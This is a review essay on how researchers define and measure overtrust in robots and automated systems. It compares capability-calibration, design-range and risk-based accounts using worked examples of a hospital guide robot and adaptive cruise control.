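# Defining overtrust in robots and autonomous systems

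## What trust and reliance mean when the other party is a machine

Researchers use "overtrust" to mean trusting a robot or automated system more than it deserves. The definition matters because the same behaviour can count as overtrust or as good sense, depending on the standard an observer applies. For example, a visitor who follows a guide robot through a smoke-filled building may be making a grave mistake, or she may be doing the most reasonable thing she can, given that she does not know the building and cannot see the exits. Researchers share workable terms for her trust and for her act of following, but they do not agree on how much trust the robot deserves or what standard to use to judge whether her trust is excessive.

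### Trust as an attitude

In their 2004 research review *Trust in automation*, John Lee and Katrina See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They use "agent" to mean another person or a piece of automation that acts on the world on someone's behalf. Their definition is now among the most common in robotics, according to *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021).

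Suppose a hospital visitor has an appointment in a wing she has never seen, and a robot in the lobby offers to lead her there. She faces uncertainty because she doesn't know the floor plan or how the robot's software works, so she can't tell beforehand whether it will take her to the right door. She is vulnerable because, if the robot fails, she could miss her appointment or, in a fire, lose her life. Following the robot would take little trust for a caretaker who knows every corridor, or for someone who is wandering about to kill time and has nothing at stake. The definition also ties trust to goals, so the visitor can sensibly trust the robot to find the clinic without trusting it at all to judge whether she needs a doctor.

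When Lee and See were writing, the most widely used definition of trust came from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 called it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. Some authors instead equate trust with the act of relying on the other party, or with the vulnerability that results. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, still found no agreed definition. He defined trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and unpredictability and use the automation nevertheless, which a researcher can measure by what people say they intend or by what they do. The visitor who follows the robot has therefore given some evidence of trust by Sheridan's measure, though she may hardly trust it by Lee and See's definition.

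### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See wanted to keep trust separate from action because workload, self-confidence and other factors also affect what people do. Defining trust as behaviour would mix it with those influences. They used Ajzen and Fishbein's scheme, in which beliefs affect attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour.

The hospital visitor believes that the robot took the patient before her to the right ward and that the hospital bought it for this job. These beliefs lead her to trust the robot. Her trust is an attitude, partly a matter of feeling, that the robot will get her where she needs to go. It inclines her to follow the robot, which is an intention. When she then walks behind it, her behaviour is reliance, which means letting a system act or decide, or acting on its output.

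According to Lee and See, whether a person intends to rely on a system depends on trust, but also on workload, self-confidence, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the system, and curiosity about how it behaves. Lack of time and mistakes in setting the system up can then affect whether the person acts on that intention. So a pilot may trust an automatic mode completely and still fly by hand, because switching the mode on would take longer than the manoeuvre. A nurse with too many patients may let a robot carry medicines even though she does not much trust it and would much rather carry them herself.

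Researchers have studied self-confidence most closely. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, in which operators could control the process manually or assign parts of it to three automatic controllers. He repeatedly asked them how much they trusted the controllers and how confident they were in their own manual control. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's general leaning for or against automation explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in how much operators used the controllers. This close fit held up when Lee changed the faults in a further experiment, but the figures don't show how much trust contributed on its own. According to Lee and See, operators with high self-confidence and low trust generally lean towards manual control,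 while those with low self-confidence lean towards the machine.

Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and performed just as well. In a study of a car navigation aid, the system's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. How much people rely on a machine therefore depends partly on their confidence in themselves.

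Overtrust is hard to study because an experimenter can observe reliance directly but has to ask about trust or infer it. When a participant follows a faulty robot down the wrong corridor, the experimenter has observed reliance. To conclude that the participant trusted the robot too much, the experimenter must also rule out haste, overload and the participant's low confidence in their own sense of direction.

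Many robot experiments study compliance, which means doing what a robot or an alarm tells one to do. Compliance is one form of reliance in the broad sense. Meyer, whose work Lee and See discuss, defined both terms more narrowly. In his usage, a person relies on a display when she does nothing because it indicates that all is well, and complies when she acts on a warning. He found that people were more cautious with warnings. The narrow definitions suit alarm panels, but responses to a robot that leads, advises and carries things are harder to sort into these two categories, so the broad sense of reliance works better for robots of this kind.

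Reliance also affects later trust, because people learn what a machine can do largely by using it. An operator who never switches on an automatic pump controller sees little of how it performs and has no occasion to correct her distrust. An operator who trusts the controller highly may check it less often, and Lee and See point out that her trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults.

### What trust rests on

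Lee and Moray proposed in 1992 that people base their trust in automation on its performance, process and purpose, and Lee and See organized their review around these three factors.

Performance is what the machine does, now and in the past, and covers its reliability, predictability and ability to do the job. A ward manager who has watched a delivery robot bring the right tray to the right bed every morning for a month trusts it because of its performance.

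Process is how the machine works and whether that suits the situation. A technician who knows that a guide robot steers by a stored floor plan can trust it for that reason, and can see why she should stop trusting it when builders move a wall. The ward manager, who knows only that the robot has a good record, would not know that the change matters.

Purpose covers what the designers built the machine to do and whether someone is now using it for that. A hotel guest who has never seen a machine move but reads "evacuation robot" on its side can base their trust only on its purpose.

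Between people, the counterpart of purpose is goodwill or loyalty, which Lee and See regard as the most central element of trust. A machine has no loyalty, but they argue that it embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may credit it with motives of its own once it takes on human traits such as speech. Trust between people also runs both ways, because each person knows the other is forming a view of them, which is not true of trust in a machine. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan tested this difference in another simulated pasteurization plant. Some operators could delegate a pump to an automatic controller, while others could delegate it to what they believed was a human colleague but was really the same controller. Only the operators who believed they had a colleague took into account how trustworthy they themselves seemed to others. Among those who knew they had a machine, trust in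 the partner was more closely related to whether they delegated. One explanation is that operators feel solely responsible when their partner is a machine but feel they share responsibility when it is a person.

The order in which the bases of trust develop matters for overtrust. In accounts of close relationships, people start from predictability and reach faith only after long acquaintance, and Muir expected trust in machines to grow the same way. In the process-control experiments she and Moray reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Faith mattered early and predictability later, the reverse of what Muir had predicted. Lee and See attribute this to new users having a clear statement of what the machine is for but almost no record of what it has done.

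People also infer one basis for trust from another. A person who knows what the designers intended guesses how the machine works, and from that estimates how well it performs. The hotel guest makes this kind of inference when she concludes that the machine is good at evacuations because it is labeled as built for them, though the label is evidence only of its intended use.

### Use, misuse and disuse

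The usual terms for faulty reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on how people work with it. Use is an operator's voluntary switching of automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and false alarms are a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can lead operators to misuse or disuse the system.

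Lee and See define misuse slightly differently, as the failures that occur when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation inappropriately. In one of their examples, the pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Zuboff found examples of disuse in her field studies of computerized plants, where some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. One operator told her that he used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable away from those cues.

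Misuse is a behaviour, and overtrust is an attitude that is only one of its possible causes, though accident reports make the two easy to equate. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* separates three errors that can lead an operator to misuse a system. She may fail to notice that she could do the task by hand, misjudge how well the automation or her own manual control would serve her, or knowingly choose the worse option. Only the misjudgement looks like overtrust, and even then she may have misjudged her own ability rather than the automation.

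The *Royal Majesty* crew's failure to intervene shows that they relied on a broken system, but it is not enough to show what they thought of that system, or whether they thought about it at all.

### From cockpits and factories to robots

By 1975, Sheridan had argued that trust might govern how people relate to automation, as it governs how they relate to each other. One of his early papers on the subject dealt with military command and control. Laboratory work followed in the later 1980s and the 1990s, much of it in simulated process plants like Lee's, alongside studies of pilots and their autopilots. The participants were usually operators or people standing in for them, and they had a task, some instruction, and time to get to know the machine.

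Aroyo and colleagues date the concept of overtrust in automation to the end of the 1990s, though one of the two works they cite for it is Lee and See's 2004 review. Robotics researchers took up the concept even later. In May 2016, Zewe's *In automation we trust* reported on Serena Booth's senior thesis about people who over-trust robots, which used a robot disguised as a cookie-delivery machine. *Conceptualizing overtrust in robots* (2017) examined why people trust a robot that has already failed. In *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) described the ethical concern about overtrust in emergencies and self-driving cars. They had earlier studied whether children and their parents might overtrust healthcare robots. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) gave the human-like shape of social robots as one reason people may overrate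 them.

As automation moved beyond the control room, the people trusting it changed. A child in a robotic exoskeleton has no operator's training, and a hotel guest may meet a guide robot only once, in a corridor its developers never saw. The definitions engineers had written for that earlier setting now had to cover both the child and the guest.

On 4 September 2020, about 25 people from fields including law, philosophy, anthropology and robotics engineering discussed overtrust at a half-day online workshop of RO-MAN, a conference on communication between robots and humans. According to Aroyo and colleagues, who wrote up the discussions, the participants found it hard to settle on necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust. They did agree that the term covers situations where people expect a system to perform beyond its actual limits. They also held that reliance was central to any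 definition.

Those two points of agreement describe different things. Expecting too much of a machine is a state of mind, which a person can be in without ever using it, while relying on a machine is an action. The write-up also quotes a definition from Wagner and colleagues that is based on risk. A workshop of 25 people doesn't represent the whole field, but expectation, reliance and risk each recur in the wider literature as an account of what makes trust excessive.

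Under Lee and See's capability account, a person overtrusts a system when her trust exceeds what the system can do. Under Wagner and colleagues' risk account, she overtrusts a robot when she underestimates how likely it is to fail her, how much she would lose if it did, or both. Under the reliance account, which is based on Parasuraman and Riley's idea of misuse, she overtrusts a system when she relies on it in a situation where she shouldn't.

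## Overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do

To apply Lee and See's capability account, an observer assesses how well a system performs and how much a person trusts it, then compares the two. This comparison is hard to make, although the account seems intuitive and many later researchers have adopted it.

### The calibration diagram

Lee and See plot trust against the automation's capability, with a diagonal line marking the points where the two match. They call trust on the line calibrated, trust above it overtrust, and trust below it distrust, meaning that a person trusts the system less than its capabilities merit. They expect calibrated trust to lead to appropriate use, overtrust to misuse and distrust to disuse, but these are only tendencies because other factors also influence reliance.

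Overtrust on this diagram is trust that exceeds what the system can do, whether that trust is high or low. A pilot who trusts a near-perfect autopilot almost completely is on the line. A hotel guest who gives a robot a 30 per cent chance of finding her room overtrusts it if it finds only one room in ten, even though she would sincerely say she doesn't trust it.

Lee and See add two further properties of trust, because a person can judge a machine correctly overall but misjudge it where it matters. One is resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose a hospital has five delivery robots, the worst of which succeeds on 50 per cent of its trips and the best on 80 per cent, and a porter expects each to succeed on between 65 and 70 per cent. His resolution is poor because his trust varies much less than the robots' capability does. He overtrusts the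 worst robot and distrusts the best. A second porter overestimates each robot's success rate by exactly 15 points. Her resolution is perfect, but she overtrusts all five. People seem to differ in resolution. According to Lee and See, several studies found that some people's trust changes substantially as automation gets better or worse, while other people's trust changes relatively little.

Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Suppose a guide robot steers well but often mishears the names of wards. A visitor whose trust has high functional specificity follows it confidently once she has checked that it heard her correctly. With low functional specificity, she trusts every part of the robot equally. Temporal specificity is how far trust changes with time and circumstances. Her trust should fall when something makes the robot less capable,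 such as a power cut or a crowd in the corridor, and recover afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that people's trust is not very specific. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 studies in which researchers tried to bring people's trust into line with what a system could do. In one study, people trusted a subsystem more than the system as a whole, but a malfunction in the subsystem reduced their trust in the whole. In another, one inaccurate system led people to trust similar systems less and check them more often, although the others worked independently of it. Low specificity made people trust a machine less in both cases, but it can also make them trust a machine too much.

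### A robot that works well in clear corridors and badly in smoke

Suppose a guide robot makes 1,000 trips, 900 through clear corridors and 100 through smoke. It succeeds on 99 per cent of the trips through clear corridors (891) and 60 per cent of the trips through smoke (60). Overall, it succeeds on 951 trips, or about 95 per cent.

A visitor who trusts the robot at 95 per cent everywhere is calibrated on average. She trusts it 4 points too little in a clear corridor, which hardly matters, but 35 points too much in smoke. The errors cancel out because clear corridors are nine times as common as smoky ones. The table compares her with two other visitors.

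| Visitor's trust | In clear corridors | In smoke | Across all trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% everywhere | 4 points too low | 35 points too high | about right |
| 99% in clear corridors, 90% in smoke | right | 30 points too high | 3 points too high |
| 80% everywhere | 19 points too low | 20 points too high | 15 points too low |

The visitor who lowers her trust to 90 per cent in smoke is closer to the robot's actual reliability in both situations than the visitor who trusts it at 95 per cent everywhere, but her average trust is further from its average reliability. The visitor who trusts it at 80 per cent trusts it too little on average but still overtrusts it in smoke.

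The 95 per cent visitor's trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity. Of the robot's 49 failures in 1,000 trips, 40 happen in smoke, yet she trusts it just as much in smoke as in clear air. A researcher who asks her at the hospital entrance how much she trusts the robot will hear "95 per cent" and correctly conclude that her trust matches its overall record. But that conclusion does not help in judging whether she should worry when the corridor ahead fills with smoke.

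### Which situations count

The robot in the example has a definite overall capability only because the example fixes how often each situation occurs. If the hospital moves it to a building where half of its trips go through smoke, its overall success rate drops to 79.5 per cent. Neither the robot nor the visitor has changed, but her 95 per cent is now about 15 points too high on average.

An observer can avoid this by judging her trust one situation at a time, but then has to decide how finely to divide the situations. Suppose the robot succeeds on 90 per cent of trips through thin smoke and 30 per cent of trips through thick smoke, and meets each equally often. Its success rate in smoke as a whole is still 60 per cent. Someone who trusts it at 60 per cent in any smoke looks calibrated if the observer treats all smoke as one situation, but overtrusts it by 30 points in thick smoke if the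 observer separates thick from thin. The observer could then divide thick smoke by whether the floor lights are on. If the observer kept dividing until every trip was its own situation, the robot's capability on each trip would be either 100 per cent or zero, and the observer would be using hindsight to say that everyone who trusted it on a failed trip had overtrusted it.

Lee and See give no rule for how finely to divide situations. A reasonable rule is to separate two situations only if the person could have told them apart at the time. A visitor can see that the smoke is thick, but she can't see that one of the robot's wheel bearings is about to seize. If it seizes, she has been unlucky but hasn't overtrusted the robot. The drawback of this rule is that overtrust then depends partly on what people can perceive. A sighted visitor and a blind one could have the same trust in the same robot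 in the same corridor, and only the sighted one would overtrust it.

### Trust and success rates have different units

The example also assumes that the visitor's trust is measured as a percentage. In many experiments, participants instead rate their agreement with statements about the system on a five- or seven-point scale. A rating of 6 out of 7 might correspond to a success rate of 60, 86 or 99 per cent, and the right figure can't be calculated from the rating alone.

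Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that nobody can directly compare trust with a system's capability, because trust "operates on a different latent scale." A latent quantity is one that researchers have to infer from what they can observe. Trust is clearly latent, and Wischnewski and colleagues argue that capability is too. Anyone can count a robot's successful trips, but the count only gives an estimate of how the robot will do on the next one.

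This is a serious objection, because one quantity can exceed another only if both are in the same unit. A person's height can't exceed their weight, for example. Without a shared unit, a researcher can still say that one visitor trusts the robot more than another does, or that people trust a good robot more than a bad one. But the researcher can't decide where to draw the diagram's diagonal, and so can't say who is above it. Lee and See's definition of trust adds to the difficulty, because it treats trust as an attitude, whereas an estimate of how often a robot succeeds is a belief.

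### Itoh's probability model

In *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, Itoh (2012) proposes a revision to this account because he thought Lee and See's treatment of calibration neglected the several dimensions of trust, such as performance and purpose. In his model, the system's trustworthiness and the person's trust are both probabilities, each calculated as a sum over situations.

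To define trustworthiness, he lists the situations in which the designers mean the system to work, s_1, s_2 and so on. A is the event that the system carries out its required function. Its trustworthiness is then

T_d = Σ P_d(A | S = s_i) × P_d(S = s_i)

The formula multiplies the probability that the system succeeds in each situation by the probability that the situation occurs, then adds the results. The subscript d marks quantities that come from the design. Assuming the guide robot's developers built it for both kinds of corridor, the sum is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.951.

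To define trust, he lists the situations in which the person thinks the system may work well, which need not be the ones the designers had in mind:

T_h = Σ P_h("A" | S′ = s_i′) × P_h(S′ = s_i′)

These probabilities are the person's own estimates. A is in quotation marks because she may be wrong about the system's function as well as about how often it succeeds.

Itoh's example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it down to keep a safe distance behind a slower vehicle. His imaginary system can brake at up to 0.25 G, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The car needs up to 0.05 G of braking in 50 per cent of situations, between 0.05 G and 0.15 G in 30 per cent, and between 0.15 G and 0.25 G in the remaining 20 per cent. The system always succeeds in the first two groups of situations and succeeds nine times in ten in the third, so its trustworthiness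 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98.

The driver in the example thinks the system can brake at up to about 0.2 G. Braking of up to 0.2 G has always worked in her experience, so she is certain that it will work again. She estimates that 0.1 G is enough in 60 per cent of situations and that the other 40 per cent need more than 0.1 G but no more than 0.2 G. Her trust is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0.

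Her trust is higher than the system's trustworthiness, 1.0 against 0.98, but Itoh says this is plainly not overtrust. He concludes that overtrust can't simply mean that the person's total is higher than the system's. Even when the totals do reveal a problem, he adds, they give a designer little help in fixing it. He therefore calls trust excessive if it meets at least one of three conditions, each corresponding to a different mistake.

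A person may overestimate the probability that a system will succeed in a situation it was designed for. Itoh thinks this should not happen in principle, because a properly designed system always works within its design range. In practice, systems malfunction, and he links this kind of overtrust to reduced vigilance against malfunctions. His main remedy is to make the system more reliable.

A user may also expect the system to work in situations outside its design range. A driver makes this mistake if she leaves the braking to her cruise control when the car in front is stopping so hard that braking at 0.25 G is not enough. Itoh relates this to the performance basis of trust.

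A driver may also be wrong about what the system is for. A conventional cruise control does not brake for a stationary car at the end of a traffic jam. Its laser radar cannot tell a car's reflectors from a guardrail's, so designers make it ignore stationary objects to keep it from braking for every guardrail. Many drivers don't know this. Itoh cites a 1995 simulator study by Nilsson in which some drivers failed to intervene as they approached a stopped queue because they believed the cruise control could handle it. He relates this mistake to the purpose basis of trust. In his own simulator experiment, he saw drivers make both this mistake and the one about the design range.

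The visitor who trusts the guide robot at 95 per cent could be making any of these mistakes, depending on what its developers intended. If they built it to work in smoke, she overestimates its chance of success within its design range. If they built it only for clear corridors, she expects it to work outside its design range. If she thinks it is looking for the safest way out when it is only following a stored route to the clinic, she is wrong about its function.

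### Does the cruise-control driver overtrust after all?

Itoh's verdict on his own example is open to doubt. The driver is certain that the system will succeed whenever 0.2 G is enough, but the system is only perfect up to 0.15 G. Situations that need between 0.15 and 0.2 G fall in a band where it fails one time in ten. If the failures are spread evenly across that band, the system succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the car needs 0.18 G, but the driver expects it to succeed every time. She therefore overestimates the probability of success within the design range, which is overtrust by Itoh's own condition.

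Her good experience doesn't change this. A system that fails at one stop in ten still has about a 12 per cent chance of making 20 stops in a row without a failure, so she may have been lucky. Her certainty might be reasonable given what she has seen, but the capability account compares trust with what the system can do, regardless of how the person came to trust it.

Itoh could reply that the system fails only near its limit, when the car needs more than 0.2 G, since he describes the fault as an occasional failure to brake at 0.25 G. If so, the driver is right to be certain below 0.2 G. Her only mistake is to think that the system can't brake harder than that, which is a small case of distrust. The example's numbers fit either reading.

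Itoh's condition also cannot be applied directly to this example, because it compares two probabilities for the same situation, and the driver and the designers divide up the situations differently. The driver's category of "more than 0.1 G, but 0.2 G is enough" is not one of the designers' categories. Applying the condition requires splitting the range at every boundary either side uses, then finding the success rate for the new band between 0.15 and 0.2 G, which the example does not give.

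His general point about totals still holds, and the guide robot shows it more clearly. Suppose a visitor knows that the robot succeeds 99 per cent of the time in clear corridors and 60 per cent in smoke, but thinks that only one trip in a hundred goes through smoke. Her total is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.01, or about 0.986, well above the robot's 0.951. Yet she doesn't expect too much of the robot in either condition; she is wrong about how often trips go through smoke. The visitor who trusts it at 95 per cent everywhere has a total that almost matches the robot's, but she does overtrust it in smoke.

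### The designers' intentions as the standard

Two of Itoh's conditions, those about the robot's design range and its function, need no common scale because they can be checked with yes-or-no questions. For design range, a researcher can ask a visitor whether she thinks the robot will work in smoke and ask the developers whether they built it for smoke. This avoids much of the objection about units, but it changes the standard. Trust is now excessive when it goes beyond what the designers intended, which may differ from what the system can do.

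The difference matters when a machine does fairly well at something its designers never planned for. Suppose the developers specify the guide robot for clear corridors only, but it succeeds 60 per cent of the time in smoke. A visitor who puts its chances in smoke at 60 per cent is on Lee and See's diagonal, because her trust matches the robot's capability. If she also counts smoke among the situations where the robot may work well, she meets Itoh's condition for overtrust, even though she is right about how well it works there.

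The developers can also raise the robot's trustworthiness by editing the manual, without changing the machine. Itoh leaves situations that need more than 0.25 G out of his cruise-control sum because they are outside the system's scope, so being unable to cope with them does not lower its trustworthiness. By the same reasoning, removing smoke from the guide robot's specification raises its trustworthiness from 0.951 to 0.99.

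One argument for Itoh's position is that the designers' specification is often the best guide available. If nobody has measured how a robot performs in smoke, for example, a person who relies on it there is guessing. But the specification only helps people who can find out what it is. Itoh notes that manufacturers sometimes keep secret the exact speed below which a cruise control ignores the vehicle ahead, although some print it in the owner's manual. One Japanese system ignored anything moving slower than 20 km/h.

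The distinction between an unsuitable situation and a mistake about function is also unclear. Itoh treats expecting the cruise control to stop for a stationary car as a mistake about function, because the system does not do that. One could equally say that its function is to slow the car down behind other vehicles, and that a stationary vehicle is a situation outside its range. The classification makes no difference to a driver approaching the end of a traffic jam, but it might matter to a designer. Itoh had already proposed a dashboard display of the system's braking limit to prevent the mistake about range. He knew of no established method for preventing the mistake about function, and wondered whether training might be the only practical solution.

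He also had doubts about the formula for trust. Nobody had shown that people's overall trust is a weighted sum of this kind, and he thought people might be unable to give estimates that obey the rules of probability. He suggested that Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of handling evidence that can leave some belief uncommitted, might describe their feelings better.

*Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (Liu and Hiraoka, 2019) defines overtrust without numbers, as trusting a system to handle a driving task that it cannot handle. Inagaki and Itoh (2013) similarly treat overtrust as a matter of diagnosing the situation, and overreliance as a matter of choosing an action. Liu and Hiraoka describe four kinds of overtrust. Two, concerning performance and purpose, are close to Itoh's. A driver overtrusts the process if she uses a lane-keeping system on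 a road with faint markings, unaware that its cameras must see the lines. She overtrusts what they call the foundation if she assumes that an imported system can read traffic signs found only in Japan.

A yes-or-no definition works well for a system that never brakes for stationary cars, but badly for a robot that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. For that robot, "cannot" is true on some trips and false on others, and the problem of hindsight returns. Liu and Hiraoka discuss a fatal crash in the United States in 2016, in which a partly automated car failed to detect a white truck in strong sunlight. After the crash, it was clear that the system could not handle the situation. As evidence that the driver trusted it too much, they cite the fact that he had held the steering wheel for only 25 seconds in the previous 37 minutes. This is good evidence that he relied on the car, but it does not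 show what he believed the car could detect.

### How researchers have measured calibration since 2023

To test whether a warning or an explanation improves calibration, experimenters still need a way to match trust with capability. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 studies that attempted this. Each study had to assess trust, specify or vary what the system could do, and relate the two. They excluded studies that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation, since a rise in trust could be good or bad depending on the system. Even in the studies they included, they found that the method of matching often limited the conclusions that could be drawn.

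Researchers most often compared people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one, and counted that trust as calibrated if people trusted the more reliable system more. This is a weak test of what Lee and See call resolution. The visitor who trusts the guide robot at 99 per cent in clear corridors and 90 per cent in smoke would pass it, although she overtrusts the robot in smoke by 30 points. Wischnewski and colleagues make the same criticism and advise against such relative measures.

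Other studies calculated the correlation between trust and reliability, which Wischnewski and colleagues consider better. But the correlation also misses overtrust. Suppose three robots succeed 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time, and a user trusts them at 60, 75 and 90 per cent. The correlation is perfect because trust rises in a straight line with success, yet the user overtrusts all three robots, the least reliable by 40 points.

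Eighteen papers used a behavioural measure, in which researchers work out the best way to use the system and measure how far people depart from it. Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either by checking the images themselves or by delegating them to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images a person ought to delegate. At one level of reliability, delegating 18 images might count as overtrusting the aid, and delegating 10 as undertrusting it. The number of images provides a common unit, but it measures reliance rather than trust. As Wischnewski and colleagues point out, a participant may delegate more images just to save herself work.

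*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow an AI system's predictions. Yet trust and reliance can differ. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes a study that recorded both how often participants agreed with an AI system and how much they said they trusted it, and the results diverged.

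Despite these weaknesses, the survey contains some evidence of overtrust in the capability sense. People generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but in some studies, including one by Jensen and colleagues, they trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable systems too little. Poor resolution would produce this pattern, as with the porter who trusts all five robots at between 65 and 70 per cent. In one study, people rated a system that had dropped from perfect reliability to 80 per cent as less reliable than one that had been at 80 per cent all along. The two systems were by then equally capable, so at most one of those ratings could be right. All 96 papers reported laboratory or online studies, and only two concerned medicine, so we know little about how well people calibrate their trust in real hospital robots.

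One of several recent approaches to the scale problem is to ignore the system's capability. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) sets cut-off points for interpreting a trust questionnaire, and treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust, whatever the system. Itoh would disagree, since he holds that complete trust in a perfect system is never excessive. Because few systems are perfect, the answer may still be a sensible reason to look more closely. But it can't identify overtrust by itself, and relying on it would miss a person who "mostly" trusts a robot that usually fails.

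Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, take the opposite approach and calculate the gap directly. Their testbed, a chatbot for legal, financial and hiring questions, scores the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness from 0 to 1. It subtracts the trustworthiness score from the trust score and labels the result "over-trust" if it exceeds a set threshold. The trust score depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers and slightly on her own ratings. The trustworthiness score starts from a general benchmark. An observer then marks events as good or bad and rates their severity, and the program combines these judgements using the Dempster–Shafer theory that Itoh had suggested for the human side.

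Both numbers run from 0 to 1, so the program can subtract one from the other, but 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in each. The designers chose how much a good event should count in the chatbot's favour. If they had made it count for more, the same user with the same chatbot might have fallen below the threshold for overtrust. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the observer's ratings are judgements and do not measure the quality of the chatbot's output. After analysing 144 recorded steps from 15 sessions, they concluded that a test of calibration should use the underlying evidence rather than the difference between two estimated numbers.

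*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) presents an experimental design, published before there were results, for measuring trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so that 80 is twice as much as 40. A player sorts puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to a robot called Otto, which sorts 20, 50 or 80 per cent of its pieces in time, depending on the round. Every 20 pieces, the belt stops and the player rates her trust in Otto. The paper also proposes a "Calibration Ratio" to express the relationship between trust and reliance.

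Even on ratio scales, equal numbers need not mean a good match. The game adjusts its speed until a player working alone can sort 80 per cent of the pieces. If she can sort a fixed number of pieces a minute, her best strategy is to give Otto the 20 per cent that she can't get to, whether Otto succeeds with 20, 50 or 80 per cent of them, because she will sort every piece she keeps and Otto will miss some of its own. If she instead gives half of the pieces to an Otto that succeeds half of the time, the share she gives equals Otto's success rate, but the pair sort 75 per cent of the pieces when they could have sorted 90 per cent.

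A simpler solution is to ask people how often they think the system is right. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) reports a study in which participants rated their trust in each of fifteen predictions by an AI system and estimated its accuracy. The estimate has the same unit as the system's real accuracy, so the difference between them is meaningful. Trust and estimated accuracy had a correlation of .87 and similar averages, 0.70 and 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who rate the same prediction several times in a row may be inclined to make their ratings agree, which would inflate the correlation. Even so, the result suggests that, at least for predictions like these, an estimate of accuracy captures most of what people express when they rate their trust.

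A researcher could use such estimates to place the guide robot's visitors on Lee and See's diagram if she asked about smoke and clear corridors separately. The estimates cover only the chance of success, so a visitor who correctly puts the robot's chance in smoke at 60 per cent is calibrated whether a wrong turn would kill her or make her late for an appointment.

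## Overtrust as misjudged risk

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) say that a person overtrusts a robot when they misunderstand the risk of an action because they underestimate how much they would lose if the robot failed, how likely that failure is, or both. Unlike the capability account, this definition includes what the person could lose.

Overtrust concerns the risk of a particular action, not of the robot as a whole. A hospital visitor may overtrust a guide robot when she follows it through smoke but not when she follows it to the cafeteria. She overtrusts it only if she underestimates the risk, so someone who judges the risk correctly and follows the robot anyway doesn't overtrust it.

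The definition doesn't require her to do anything. If she underestimates the risk of following the robot but stays in the lobby because she has no appointment, she still overtrusts it. The definition also doesn't mention what she would gain by following the robot.

### From the trust fall to the 2018 definition

The definition came from an attempt to describe trust in terms that a robot could compute. Wagner and Arkin (2011) adapted Lee and See's definition, describing trust as a belief that another party will act to reduce one's risk in a situation where one has put something at risk. They replaced Lee and See's "attitude" with "belief" because other researchers had already expressed beliefs as probabilities, and they thought the change did not affect the definition. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, kept this definition. They preferred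 "risk" to the "vulnerability" in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition because risk is more precise and easier to program.

Both papers use the example of a trust fall, in which one person leans back for a partner to catch her. In Wagner and Arkin's version, she gets 6 points if he catches her, loses 6 if he doesn't, and gets 0 if she stays upright. Leaning back is her best choice if he catches her and her worst if he doesn't, while staying upright is safe either way. She must commit before he acts, and she must believe he is likely enough to catch her. Wagner and Arkin use these features to identify situations that call for trust.

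Wagner and colleagues then calculate her risk as

R = L × p

L is the difference between her outcome if he catches her and her outcome if he doesn't, which here is 6 − (−6) = 12. The probability p is her estimate of the chance that he lets her fall. If she puts it at 10 per cent, her risk is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. She compares this with how much risk of that kind she is willing to take at that moment. Her estimates depend on her partner (who may look weak or distracted), herself (she may have a bad back) and the situation (she may be standing over soft grass or rusty nails). She decides based on the risk she perceives, even if the true risk is different.

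The 2018 definition of overtrust closely fits the formula that risk is loss multiplied by probability. A person can underestimate the risk by underestimating either the loss or its probability.

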